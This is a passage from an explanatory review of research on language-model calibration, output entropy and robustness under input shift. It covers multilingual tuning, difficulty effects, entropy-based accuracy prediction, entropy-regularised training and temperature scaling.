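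In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues carried out what they believed was the first large, rigorous comparison of uncertainty methods under input shift. They corrupted images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, each at five strengths. They also replaced a growing share of the category values in a dataset of advertising clicks. The networks they tested are small by current standards, but later work still uses the comparison as a reference point.

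The table gives ECE for four of the methods. Temperature scaling uses a single temperature chosen on familiar validation data. The dropout method averages the predictions from many runs with dropout, and the ensemble averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks.

| | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Advertising, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
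| Unmodified network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 |

Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the shift grew, with every method tested. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling and the ensemble had similar median errors, but the ensemble did much better at the upper quartile, where the corruptions were more damaging. A single temperature that suits familiar images does not lower confidence enough when accuracy falls steeply. On the advertising data, temperature scaling made calibration slightly worse. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not reproduce the ensemble's advantage.

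A small text experiment gives some support to the idea that entropy rises with shift. Ovadia and colleagues trained a recurrent network to sort newsgroup posts into ten topics, then tested it on posts about ten other topics and on sentences from an unrelated collection. None of the ten labels fit these inputs, so high entropy was the best response. With most methods, entropy was highest on the unrelated sentences and lowest on posts about the original topics. But only the ensemble had consistently higher entropy on the milder shift, the other newsgroup topics.

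In image experiments, however, most methods produced low entropy and high confidence when networks trained on handwritten digits were shown letters. Letters share strokes and curves with digits, and these familiar features may keep the networks from drifting towards the constant guess.

### Languages that are rare in the tuning data

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tested how tuning affects confidence in languages that are scarce or absent in the tuning data. They tuned three open base models on instruction datasets and gave them the same multiple-choice questions in 42 languages. The table shows results for the smallest model, Gemma2-2B, before and after tuning on OpenHermes. With four options per question, entropy can be at most 1.39 nats. Many of the published values are higher, so they are presumably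 in bits, and the table converts them to nats.

| | English | Spanish | Arabic | Bengali | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, base | 46.1% | 38.1% | 32.9% | 30.1% | 26.8% |
| Accuracy, tuned | 52.9% | 45.8% | 37.6% | 33.2% | 28.1% |
| Entropy, base | 1.08 | 1.19 | 1.27 | 1.26 | 1.31 |
| Entropy, tuned | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 1.02 |
| ECE, base | 0.032 | 0.042 | 0.055 | 0.069 | 0.071 |
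| ECE, tuned | 0.311 | 0.323 | 0.354 | 0.373 | 0.187 |

Tuning lowered entropy and raised ECE in all five languages. Huang and colleagues emphasise that confidence rose in rarer languages with little or no gain in accuracy. In Amharic, for example, accuracy improved by 1.3 points while ECE more than doubled.

However, most of the tuned model's overconfidence was already present in English, the language it handled best. Tuning raised ECE in English by 0.279, and moving the tuned model from English to Bengali raised it by only another 0.062.

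Its confidence also fell in the rarer languages. ECE is at least the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so average confidence in Amharic was at most 47%. In English it was probably close to 84%, assuming that nearly all the calibration error was overconfidence. From English to Amharic, confidence therefore fell by roughly 37 points, while accuracy fell by 25. Amharic had the highest entropy of the five languages and, after tuning, the lowest ECE, as one would expect if the model had moved towards giving all four options equal probability.

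By contrast, the tuned model's accuracy fell by about 20 points from English to Bengali, while its confidence fell by only about 13. The model became less certain but more overconfident, so an increase in entropy under shift is not enough to keep a model calibrated.

The larger models changed much less. Tuning on OpenHermes raised average ECE across all 42 languages from 0.051 to 0.317 for Gemma2-2B, from 0.023 to 0.071 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.041 to 0.053 for Mistral-7B. After tuning on another dataset, Tulu3Mixture, Mistral-7B was better calibrated in Amharic (ECE 0.063) than in English (0.110). An unfamiliar language therefore doesn't always increase overconfidence, even when accuracy is much lower.

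### Hard questions and easy ones

Shifted questions are often harder, and difficulty can make a model overconfident even when the type of question is familiar. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 to state their confidence on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where they were right only 58.6% of the time, but mostly underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

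These question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test, LifeEval, that changes difficulty while keeping the task the same. Each prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model predicts the age at death and states how likely the prediction is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers compare this with the actual probability from US life tables, so they don't need to collect individual outcomes.

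For the one-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. For the twenty-year margin, their average confidence was 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%. The models were overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on the easiest. This pattern also occurs in people, and psychologists call it the hard-easy effect.

Between the two margins, the actual probability rose by 82 points and confidence by only 46. A straight line through the two results is

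$$\text{confidence} \approx 29\% + 0.56 \times \text{accuracy}$$

On this line, confidence equals accuracy at about 66%. The models are overconfident when accuracy is below that point and underconfident when it is above. The exact numbers apply only to LifeEval, but any model whose confidence responds too weakly to difficulty will show a similar pattern. Random noise in stated confidence can also produce this pattern by weakening the relation between confidence and accuracy.

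The size of the effect varied greatly between models. Michael and colleagues found that for each point the best possible score fell, overconfidence rose by an average of 0.17 points in the five reasoning models, which write out a line of thought before answering, and 0.73 points in the six others. The figure for Claude Haiku 3 was almost 1, so its stated confidence hardly changed with difficulty. The reasoning models also had a lower average expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.037 against 0.150. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the actual probability, compared with 0.48 for the other models.

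LifeEval involves little input shift, because the wording and the task stay almost the same from one question to the next. It still suggests why shift often increases overconfidence. If new inputs are harder, accuracy falls, and confidence that responds only weakly to difficulty falls less. To separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty, a study would have to compare familiar and unfamiliar questions that are equally hard.

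Missing information can cause the same problem. LifeEval includes no information about a person's health or habits, so no model could reliably predict the exact age at death. A calibrated model would have low confidence for narrow margins, but these models did not lower theirs enough.

These results concern stated confidence, but Michael and colleagues also examined token probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. The two measures had similar calibration errors, but token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence. The researchers point out that this comparison is flawed because once a model has written "the answer should be C" in its reasoning, the token C becomes very likely whether or not C is correct.

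### Willingness to answer

A model can also decline to answer a difficult question. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. The firm takes the questions that a model did not answer correctly and calculates the share for which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. It calls this share the hallucination rate.

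This rate measures a model's tendency to answer, not its entropy. A model can keep guessing when its entropy over answers is high, as DeepSeek-V3 did with a birthday. A model could also put 90% of its probability on one answer and still abstain if its developers had trained it to answer only when almost certain. A low rate may therefore reflect a strict rule for abstaining, and it doesn't show that a model has higher entropy or better-calibrated probabilities.

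### Confidence and rewording

A model's confidence can be too high overall and still be useful, provided that answers with lower entropy are more often correct. Rewording is a mild shift, and here confidence does at least indicate which answers are stable. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, put each question to a model with 12 different prompts and measured how often a pair of prompts led to different results, one right and one wrong. If $k$ of the 12 answers are right, this sensitivity is

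$$S = \frac{k(12-k)}{66}$$

It is 0 when all 12 answers are right or all are wrong, 0.17 when one differs from the rest, and 0.55 when half are right.

Zhuo and colleagues compared sensitivity with confidence on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, measuring confidence as the average probability of the model's top option. Confidence was highest on the least sensitive questions in all three models they tested. They report only a chart of averages, without a correlation coefficient.

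The size of the logit gap probably explains much of this. With two options, the gap is 4.6 at 99% confidence but only 0.4 at 60%, so a small change in the logits can reverse the less confident answer. A stable answer can still be wrong, though, because a question also has zero sensitivity when the model gives the same wrong answer with every prompt.

Raising a model's confidence would not necessarily make it more stable. If a developer doubled all its logits, the gaps between them would double, but so would the changes that rewording causes, so the top answer to every prompt would stay the same. The finding therefore applies to different questions put to the same model, and cannot show whether a model with lower entropy is more robust than one with higher entropy.

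### Estimating accuracy on unseen benchmarks

Entropy can also help predict a model's accuracy on a new set of questions. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) tested this in *Entropy Sentinel* with nine open models of 3 to 20 billion parameters and ten benchmarks in mathematics and science. They recorded the entropy at each step of a response, counting only the 20 most likely tokens, and summarised it with statistics such as the mean, the maximum and several percentiles. They then trained a small classifier on labelled responses to estimate from these statistics the chance that an answer was correct, and averaged the estimates over a benchmark to predict the model's accuracy on it.

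The researchers trained the classifier on two benchmarks and tested it on the other eight. When the training pair combined easy school problems with hard olympiad problems, the accuracy estimates were off by an average of 3 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model. With two benchmarks of intermediate difficulty, the average error was 9 to 19 points. In both cases, the correlation between estimated and true accuracy was above 0.8 for every model.

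Training on questions of mixed difficulty probably helps because the classifier gets examples of entropy in both successes and failures. The worst pair contained only hard benchmarks, with a median error of 26 points. The choice of classifier mattered much less. Simply applying a threshold to the highest token entropy in a response worked as well as the main classifier with the easy-and-hard pair, and better with the intermediate pair.

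Entropy was much less reliable for judging single answers. On the MATH benchmark, the highest token entropy had an AUROC of 0.92 for Qwen3-4B but only 0.54 for the larger Qwen3-8B. The error in predicted accuracy was almost unrelated to how well the classifier separated right answers from wrong ones. For example, if a model got 80% of answers right on an easy benchmark and 30% on a hard one, a classifier that assigned those probabilities to every answer would predict both accuracies perfectly but would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either benchmark.

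These results show that entropy helps predict accuracy on new benchmarks, but not that the models' own probabilities are calibrated there. The classifier has to learn from labelled answers how entropy relates to accuracy for each model. The relation was less reliable in open-ended conversation, where entropy-based estimates closely tracked another language model's ratings of responses in unseen categories for only four of the nine models.

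### Entities in financial text

In *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the ranking of individual predictions as the input shifted from company filings to financial news and then to general tweets. They trained two models on filings to find the names of people, organisations and places. One was BERT, an encoder that labels each word in a sentence. The other was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small generative model that writes out a list of the names it finds.

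| | Filings | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder: share of extracted names correct | 66.7% | 39.1% | 35.2% |
| Encoder: ECE | 0.102 | 0.071 | 0.074 |
| Encoder: AUROC | 0.922 | 0.633 | 0.615 |
| Generative model: share of extracted names correct | 40.5% | 30.7% | 30.8% |
| Generative model: ECE | 0.362 | 0.407 | 0.370 |
| Generative model: AUROC | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.721 |

The generative model's figures are based on the probability of the tokens in each name. Its AUROC fell less than the encoder's, so on unfamiliar text its confidence better distinguished right names from wrong ones. It was also the weaker model on filings and remained severely overconfident throughout.

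The encoder's results show that a model can stay calibrated after a shift even when its confidence no longer reliably ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Its ECE stayed low, so its average confidence must have fallen roughly in step with the share of correct names. By this measure, it came close to the ideal response that Ovadia and colleagues describe. But within the news articles and within the tweets, its confidence was not much better than chance at telling correct names from wrong ones.

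For the generative model, the result also depended on which tokens the researchers counted. When they used the average probability of the whole output, AUROC was higher on filings, at 0.839, but fell to 0.661 on news and 0.626 on tweets. On tweets, this average stayed above 90% even for wrong predictions. Much of the output consists of brackets and field names, which the model predicts with near certainty on any text, so a low average entropy over tokens may show only that a model has learned the output format.

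Zheng and colleagues also sampled five outputs for each sentence and measured confidence in a name as the share of outputs that contained it. This sampled confidence was much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.10 to 0.12 on all three kinds of text. On both news and tweets, however, the most confident group of names was no longer the most accurate. In the tweets, the model often labelled prominent capitalised words as people or organisations in all five samples. Capital letters are a useful cue in company filings, and the model kept relying on them where they were misleading.

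Confidence became less useful for finding reliable sentences as the shift grew. On filings, 34.3% of sentences contained at least one error, but this fell below 2% when the researchers kept only the 40% with the highest confidence. On news, the error rate fell from 58.8% to between about 15% and 25% when they kept only a small share of the sentences. On tweets, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and none of the confidence measures could identify a usefully large group of reliable ones.

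## Whether models with lower entropy are less robust

The last claim in the hypothesis is that low output entropy makes a model less robust, meaning it loses more accuracy when its inputs change. Testing this requires comparing different models, or different training runs of one model, on the same shifted inputs. ProSA compared the confident and unconfident answers of a single model, which can't test the claim because the questions differ too.

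### What a fair comparison needs

Raising a trained model's temperature raises its entropy but never changes its top token, even on shifted inputs. Entropy can still affect accuracy if the model samples its tokens, because it determines how often the model picks an unlikely one. Entropy during training can also influence what the model learns, because a model that tries more solutions may find some that work on a wider range of inputs.

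To study the effect on learning, researchers have to compare separately trained models, which usually differ in other ways besides entropy, such as accuracy. A calibrated model's entropy falls as its predictions improve, and models that do better on familiar inputs often do better on shifted ones too, so low entropy can look helpful when it is only a by-product of learning. Schoots and Cope (2023), in *Low-Entropy Latent Variables Hurt Out-of-Distribution Performance*, correct for this in a standard way by plotting accuracy on shifted inputs against accuracy on familiar ones and fitting a line to the unmodified models. A modification counts as improving robustness only if it raises a model above that line.

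Models with different entropy may also differ in how long they were trained. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares versions of a model after different amounts of supervised fine-tuning. The longest-trained version had a token entropy of 0.024, against 0.184 for a moderately trained one. Their accuracy on MATH-500 was almost the same, at 15.8% and 15.2%. But the longest-trained version's training loss had fallen from 0.111 to 0.002, so it had nearly memorised its examples. If it then did worse on a new task, memorisation would explain the failure just as well as low entropy.

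Models may also differ in their training data, and more varied data can raise both entropy and robustness. The two would then rise together even if neither affected the other. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning with varied prompts and worked reasoning matched or outperformed reinforcement learning on the paper's decision-making tasks. It traces much of the difference in generalisation between the two methods to fine-tuning sets that repeat one fixed prompt, whereas many researchers believe that supervised fine-tuning itself makes models memorise and reinforcement learning makes them generalise.

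### Nineteen training runs from one model

Jin and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using different controls on entropy in different runs. Some runs changed the limits on how far an update could move a token's probability. Others kept entropy above a threshold or changed the weight of rewarded tokens, which are the main cause of entropy collapse. The 19 resulting models had final token entropies between 0.015 and 0.884 nats.

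The researchers tested each model on five mathematics benchmarks and two kinds of task that were not in the training data: programming (LiveCodeBench) and instruction following (IF-Eval). IF-Eval checks whether a response obeys requirements such as a word limit. They sampled 64 responses to each question at a temperature of 1 and recorded the share that passed. The table shows six of the runs.

| Training run | Entropy (nats) | Mathematics | Code | Instruction following | Average of code and instructions |
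|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalised tokens | 0.015 | 42.3% | 10.9% | 28.2% | 19.6% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 12.4% | 29.8% | 21.1% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 7.9% | 30.2% | 19.0% |
| Entropy kept near its starting level | 0.309 | 45.4% | 6.3% | 29.7% | 18.0% |
| Looser upper limit on updates | 0.539 | 44.0% | 5.9% | 31.4% | 18.6% |
| No rewarded tokens | 0.884 | 42.7% | 3.6% | 33.7% | 18.7% |

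Average accuracy in mathematics was between 42.2% and 45.7% in all 19 runs, so differences in accuracy on this familiar subject can't explain much of the variation elsewhere.

Jin and colleagues measured the relation between entropy and score with Spearman's correlation, which compares rank orders and runs from –1 to 1. Runs with lower entropy tended to score higher on code (a correlation of –0.89) but lower on instruction following (0.63). On the average of the two tasks, the best run had an entropy of only 0.018, and the run with the highest entropy was third from last. Across all 19 runs, the correlation between entropy and this average is about –0.70, whereas the hypothesis predicts a positive correlation.

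That average is limited evidence because it combines two opposite trends. Code scores varied by almost 9 points and instruction-following scores by less than 6, so the average mostly follows the code scores.

Low-entropy models' advantage in code may come partly from sampling. One bad token can make a program fail, and a model with high entropy samples unlikely tokens more often. If each token has a 0.5% chance of ruining a 300-token program, only 22% of programs avoid such an error, compared with 74% if the chance is 0.1%. The correlation between entropy and the score for solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts was only –0.19, which fits this explanation. Low-entropy models wrote correct programs more reliably but could not solve a much wider range of problems.

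High entropy didn't preserve that range either. Before training, the model passed 55.3% of the code and instruction-following tests at least once in 64 attempts. Every trained model passed fewer, and the highest-entropy one passed the fewest, at 44.3%.

It is unclear why instruction following showed the opposite result. A low-entropy model may stick more closely to the format of a mathematical solution and so break instructions about form. But the pattern did not recur when Jin and colleagues trained on fewer problems. Training on only 616 randomly chosen problems lowered entropy from 0.118 to 0.029 nats and accuracy on the familiar mathematics problems from 44.1% to 41.2%. Scores on the unfamiliar tasks rose, from 7.9% to 10.0% on code and from 30.2% to 31.2% on instruction following.

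Jin and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in six ways. Runs with lower entropy tended to score better on both tasks, with correlations of –0.54 for code and –0.83 for instruction following. With only six runs, a correlation as strong as –0.83 in either direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The run with the highest entropy, 2.18 nats, was also the worst at mathematics, so low accuracy in general could explain its poor results. Still, the correlation for instruction following changed sign, which suggests that entropy has no consistent effect on this task.

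The experiments do support the link between low entropy and overconfidence. Penalising entropy in Qwen raised the probabilities of both right and wrong responses and narrowed the gap between them, and the results for Llama were similar. Leaving out penalised tokens made this gap smaller than after ordinary GRPO, while leaving out rewarded tokens made it larger. Lower entropy therefore made confidence less informative without consistently reducing accuracy on unfamiliar tasks.

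The study is limited because both sets of runs trained only on mathematics, and almost all started from the same model. The entropy values come from the end of training, but the tests used the checkpoint that did best on a validation benchmark. The tests changed the whole task rather than rewording familiar problems or moving them to a new domain. Every trained Qwen model did at least as well as the starting model on both tasks, so the experiment measured how much of the benefit of training carried over, not how much accuracy was lost under a shift.

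### Diversity after preference tuning

Preference tuning usually makes a model's responses less varied. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) found that preference tuning reduced diversity compared with supervised fine-tuning but generalised better to new inputs. If less varied models were always less robust, it would have generalised worse. However, the two kinds of training also use different data and objectives, so the result doesn't show that lower diversity caused the better generalisation.

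A comparison within preference tuning gave the opposite result. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) added a reward for novelty, which made responses more varied, and used MT-Bench, a set of general conversation questions, as a test outside the training distribution. GPT-4, as judge, scored the more varied models higher than ordinarily tuned ones. For two of the models, this was true even though both versions had similar scores from the reward model.

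This is a fairer comparison, because the two versions share most of their training and, for those two models, performed similarly on the original task. But the novelty reward may have changed other things besides diversity, and a judge's preferences are weaker evidence than a count of correct answers. The more varied models won 22% to 33% of direct comparisons, which is an advantage only if they lost less often than they won and tied the rest.

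### Teaching models to be unsure

If low entropy on unfamiliar inputs causes failures, training a model to have high entropy on strange inputs might make it more robust. *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022) tested this with BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models that answer a question by marking the start and end of the answer in a passage.

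Such models often answer even when the input no longer makes sense. When Shinoda and colleagues deleted words such as "the" and "which", BERT still scored 54.2 on F1, while people scored 28.1. F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. They took this as a sign that the models relied on superficial cues. They hoped that making the models' predictions less certain on damaged inputs would force the models to use grammar and word order, and so perform better in other domains.

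They damaged training questions in four ways, by deleting function words, deleting the question, shuffling the words in each sentence and shuffling the sentences. The training loss then rewarded high entropy on the damaged versions $X_\sigma$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} - \sum_\sigma \lambda_\sigma H(Y \mid X_\sigma)$$

The constants $\lambda_\sigma$ set the strength of each term. Training raised entropy to its maximum of 11.9 nats on nearly all the damaged inputs and left it almost unchanged on ordinary ones. The table gives F1 scores on the original SQuAD questions, on five other question sets and on SQuAD passages with a misleading sentence added.

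| | BERT, ordinary training | BERT, with entropy terms | RoBERTa, ordinary training | RoBERTa, with entropy terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 88.0 | 88.0 | 91.2 | 91.3 |
| SearchQA | 27.3 | 28.0 | 30.7 | 14.4 |
| HotpotQA | 60.6 | 60.7 | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| Natural Questions | 59.1 | 56.9 | 61.8 | 25.3 |
| NewsQA | 55.8 | 55.3 | 64.3 | 63.6 |
| TriviaQA | 58.5 | 57.9 | 62.7 | 60.6 |
| Misleading sentence | 50.8 | 50.7 | 62.6 | 61.9 |

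The entropy terms produced no clear improvement anywhere and two very large drops in score. The term for shuffled sentences probably caused most of the damage. When RoBERTa was trained with only that term, its score on Natural Questions fell to 17.5. BERT avoided the large drops, and it never learned to be unsure about shuffled sentences. Its entropy on them stayed at about 1.5 nats.

A likely explanation is that some passages in the other sets resemble shuffled text. SearchQA's passages, for instance, are strings of snippets from search results. RoBERTa may have responded to them as it does to shuffled text, spreading its probability over the whole passage so that no answer was clearly best. Its higher entropy would then have directly caused its errors.

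The models also learned to recognise only particular kinds of damage. After BERT was trained to give high-entropy outputs when the question was missing, its entropy on inputs without function words was 3.7 nats, only slightly above the ordinary model's 3.4 nats. The experiment shows that high entropy on some unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make a model robust to others, but it therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from raising entropy on more natural shifts.

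### A proposed trade-off between stability and accuracy

According to a lemma in *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, a higher-entropy model changes its predictions less when the input changes slightly, such as through rewording, but is also less accurate. Only part of the lemma is correct, and that part holds only for one way of raising entropy.

The lemma's proof assumes that the higher-entropy model mixes its original distribution $p$ over $K$ options with equal probabilities:

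$$p'_y = (1-\gamma)\,p_y + \frac{\gamma}{K}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the share of the equal distribution. Let $q$ be the original prediction for a reworded input, and $q'$ its mixed version. The difference between predictions is their Jensen–Shannon divergence $D$, which is zero for identical distributions and at most 0.69 nats. Because this divergence is convex,

$$D(p', q') \le (1-\gamma)\,D(p, q)$$

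so mixing does make the predictions more alike. The paper's proof has a stronger factor, $(1-\gamma)^2$, which is wrong in general. Suppose a model chooses among a very large number of options, and rewording moves all its probability from one to another. Mixing in equal parts halves the divergence, from 0.69 to 0.35 nats, but the stronger factor would give 0.17.

The claimed loss of accuracy comes from an unusual definition of risk. The paper calculates a model's risk as if the correct answers were distributed according to the model's own predictions. With right-or-wrong scoring, this risk is one minus the model's confidence, so it rises whenever confidence falls, even if the model makes no more mistakes. Mixing doesn't change the order of the options, so the top answer to each wording stays the same, and so does its accuracy. Accuracy falls only if the model samples its answers. With four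 options and $\gamma = 0.2$, for example, a model that samples the right answer 80% of the time would do so 69% of the time after mixing.

Raising the temperature to increase entropy can make a model's outputs less stable under rewording. Suppose a model gives three options logits of 10, 0 and –10, and rewording swaps the last two. At a temperature of 1, nearly all the probability is on the first option in both cases, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two output distributions is 0.00003 nats. At a temperature of 5, entropy rises from 0.0005 to 0.44 nats, and the divergence rises to 0.044 nats, more than a thousand times higher. The swap has a larger effect at the higher temperature because the two less likely options have more probability.

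The paper reports a training method that penalises a model when rewording changes its predictions more than its entropy warrants. In question answering, this penalty raised accuracy on altered questions from 61.8% to 68.1%. The paper doesn't test the lemma, and the gain can't be attributed to higher entropy because a model can also reduce the penalty by making its predictions more stable. The result is also hard to assess because the paper doesn't identify the model or the datasets.

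### Training for low entropy

Some researchers lower entropy deliberately. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning without any correct answers. For a response of $T$ tokens, the reward is the negative of its average token entropy:

$$R(y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

The method builds on Tent, an earlier technique that adapts a classifier to shifted inputs by lowering its entropy on them. Tent is based on the assumption that high entropy on new inputs is a sign that the model has not yet adapted to them, which is nearly the reverse of the hypothesis.

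The entropy reward improved accuracy in most of the tests. For Qwen2.5-7B, it raised accuracy from 76.2% to 82.3% on the MATH500 problems and from 11.0% to 27.0% on the 2024 AIME competition. A model rewarded only for formatting its answers correctly reached 77.4% and 15.6% on the same tests. Random rewards also raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over five benchmarks, from 50.2% to 52.8%, but the entropy reward raised it to 57.7%.

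Rewarding low-entropy responses can improve accuracy when those responses are more often correct, because the reward then favours right answers without anyone checking them. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that accuracy and confidence rose together during training, and that entropy in the last few tokens of a response was most closely related to accuracy. If a shift made confident answers no more accurate than others, as happened with names in financial tweets, the same reward would not be expected to improve accuracy and might reinforce confident errors.

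In most of these tests, the model trained on the test questions themselves, without the answers, so the results measure adaptation to known inputs rather than robustness to new ones. Only GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had separate training and test questions. On GSM8K, the entropy reward scored within one point of the formatting reward for five of the six models. The sixth, Mistral-7B, reached 49.2% with the entropy reward and 39.3% with the formatting reward.

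Supervised fine-tuning can also include a term that lowers entropy. Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Entropy Regularization*, add the model's token entropy to the cross-entropy loss:

$$\ell = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[-\ln \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The entropy term has a positive sign, so minimising the loss lowers entropy. Pereyra and colleagues did the opposite and penalised low entropy.

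The argument that models with lower entropy are less robust applies to problems with several correct answers. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability a model gives to the answer in the training set, not on how it divides the rest between other correct answers and wrong ones. Suppose each question has two correct answers and one wrong one, and the training set contains only one of the correct answers. One model gives each correct answer 50%. Another has memorised which answer appeared and gives it 62.5%, the other correct answer 12.5% and the wrong one 25%. The second model has the lower loss, 0.47 nats against 0.69, even though it is wrong a quarter of the time.

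The model that is always right has lower entropy than the other model, 0.69 nats compared with 0.90. When the loss includes the entropy term, it also has the lower loss if $\lambda$ is above about 1.08. The entropy term favors it because putting probability on the wrong answer adds to the entropy. If a model's most likely answer were wrong, lowering entropy could instead put more probability on that answer.

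The term raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 49.1% to 58.2%. On basic Python problems, accuracy rose from 52.7% to 57.1% at $\lambda = 1$ but only to 53.8% at $\lambda = 6$. On the harder MATH problems, the best setting raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 42.0% to 47.2%. Most of the gain disappeared when the training examples contained final answers without working, as expected from the argument about multiple solutions.

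The entropy term may have produced part of these gains by limiting the harm from fine-tuning. Prabhudesai and colleagues measured 74.5% on GSM8K for the same 1.5-billion-parameter model before any further training. The two studies may have used different prompts, but the gap suggests that fine-tuning made this model less accurate. The test problems also came from the same datasets as the training problems, so the results show that lower entropy can improve accuracy on familiar kinds of problem but provide no evidence about input shift.

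### Evidence that variety helps

The strongest support for the hypothesis in language models comes from an experiment on the choice of fine-tuning examples. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on varied solutions with models fine-tuned on similar ones. Both then went through the same reinforcement learning. The puzzles had difficulty levels from 1 to 5 in supervised fine-tuning, up to 10 in reinforcement learning, and up to 15 in the tests.

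OLMo3-7B did better at every level of difficulty when trained on varied solutions, including levels above any in training. On types of puzzle absent from supervised fine-tuning, the share solved at least once in eight attempts was 16.9 percentage points higher. Of the problems that only one of the two models solved, the model trained on varied solutions solved 1,133 and the other solved 53. Two sizes of Qwen3 also did better with varied solutions.

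This experiment holds the reinforcement learning constant and tests problems harder than any the models had seen, so it is good evidence that variety in training improves generalisation. However, it changes the examples, not entropy itself. Varied solutions teach a model more methods, which would help even if its final entropy were low. The unfamiliar types of puzzle also appeared in the later reinforcement learning, so the model had practised them before the test.

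A theoretical paper, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), makes a similar argument about coverage. In its simplified model, each kind of problem has $K$ possible answers, and the answers that are common in the test can differ from those that are common in training. Supervised fine-tuning generalises well if each answer needed in the test had a probability of at least $1/\log K$ in training. Reinforcement learning generalises because it explores and learns a balanced distribution over answers. A spread-out distribution helps in this model because it keeps alternatives available when the test changes. But large language models often lose entropy during reinforcement learning, so in practice they may not keep the balanced distribution described in the theory.

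Schoots and Cope found a benefit from removing low-entropy parts of a network, but they studied small image models and measured entropy inside the network, not at its output. They trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10. One network turned an image into a string of 64 to 512 bits, and the other used the string to pick out that image from a group. After training, they removed up to a quarter of the bits by setting them to 0.5, midway between 0 and 1. They then tested the networks on images of handwritten digits, plant leaves and tissue samples. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

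| Bits removed | CIFAR-10 | Digits | Leaves | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest entropy | +1.6 | +9.4 | +3.0 | –2.0 |
| Highest entropy | –4.3 | –16.6 | –18.5 | –7.8 |
| Random | +2.5 | +4.2 | +2.1 | +3.4 |

Removing low-entropy bits helped on digits and leaves but did harm on tissue samples, whereas removing random bits helped on all three. Removing low-entropy bits was therefore clearly better than removing random ones only on digits, by about 5 points. Results also varied widely between models, and the benefit was larger for those trained to choose from small groups of images. Schoots and Cope suggest that a network is less reliable at learning when to use a feature that rarely changes, but they could not explain why removing bits also improved accuracy on CIFAR-10.

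Their measure of entropy also differs from output entropy, because it describes how much a bit varies across a whole dataset rather than how unsure the model is about one input. A bit that is 1 for only 1% of images has an entropy of 0.06 nats. A classifier that is certain about every image but chooses each of ten classes equally often has zero output entropy on each image, while its answers across the dataset have the maximum entropy of 2.30 nats. Removing rarely used internal features therefore does not test whether confident predictions make a model less robust.

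## Recalibrating a trained model

Developers can limit a model's confidence during training, or recalibrate the model afterwards by changing the confidence attached to its answers. Most recalibration methods fit the correction to a sample of answers, so a correction that works on familiar inputs may fail on shifted ones.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest method divides every logit by a single temperature $T$ before the softmax:

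$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

To choose $T$, a developer collects $n$ questions that the model did not train on, together with their correct answers $y$, and minimises the average log loss:

$$\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \ln p_{y_k}^{(T)}(x_k)$$

Fitting $T$ on the training questions would not work, because a model often ranks the correct answer first on all of them. A smaller $T$, which makes the logits larger, then always lowers the loss, so the fit would push $T$ towards zero and make the model more confident instead of less.

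Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the options. It can therefore correct a model's confidence, but it can't improve accuracy under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most likely token.

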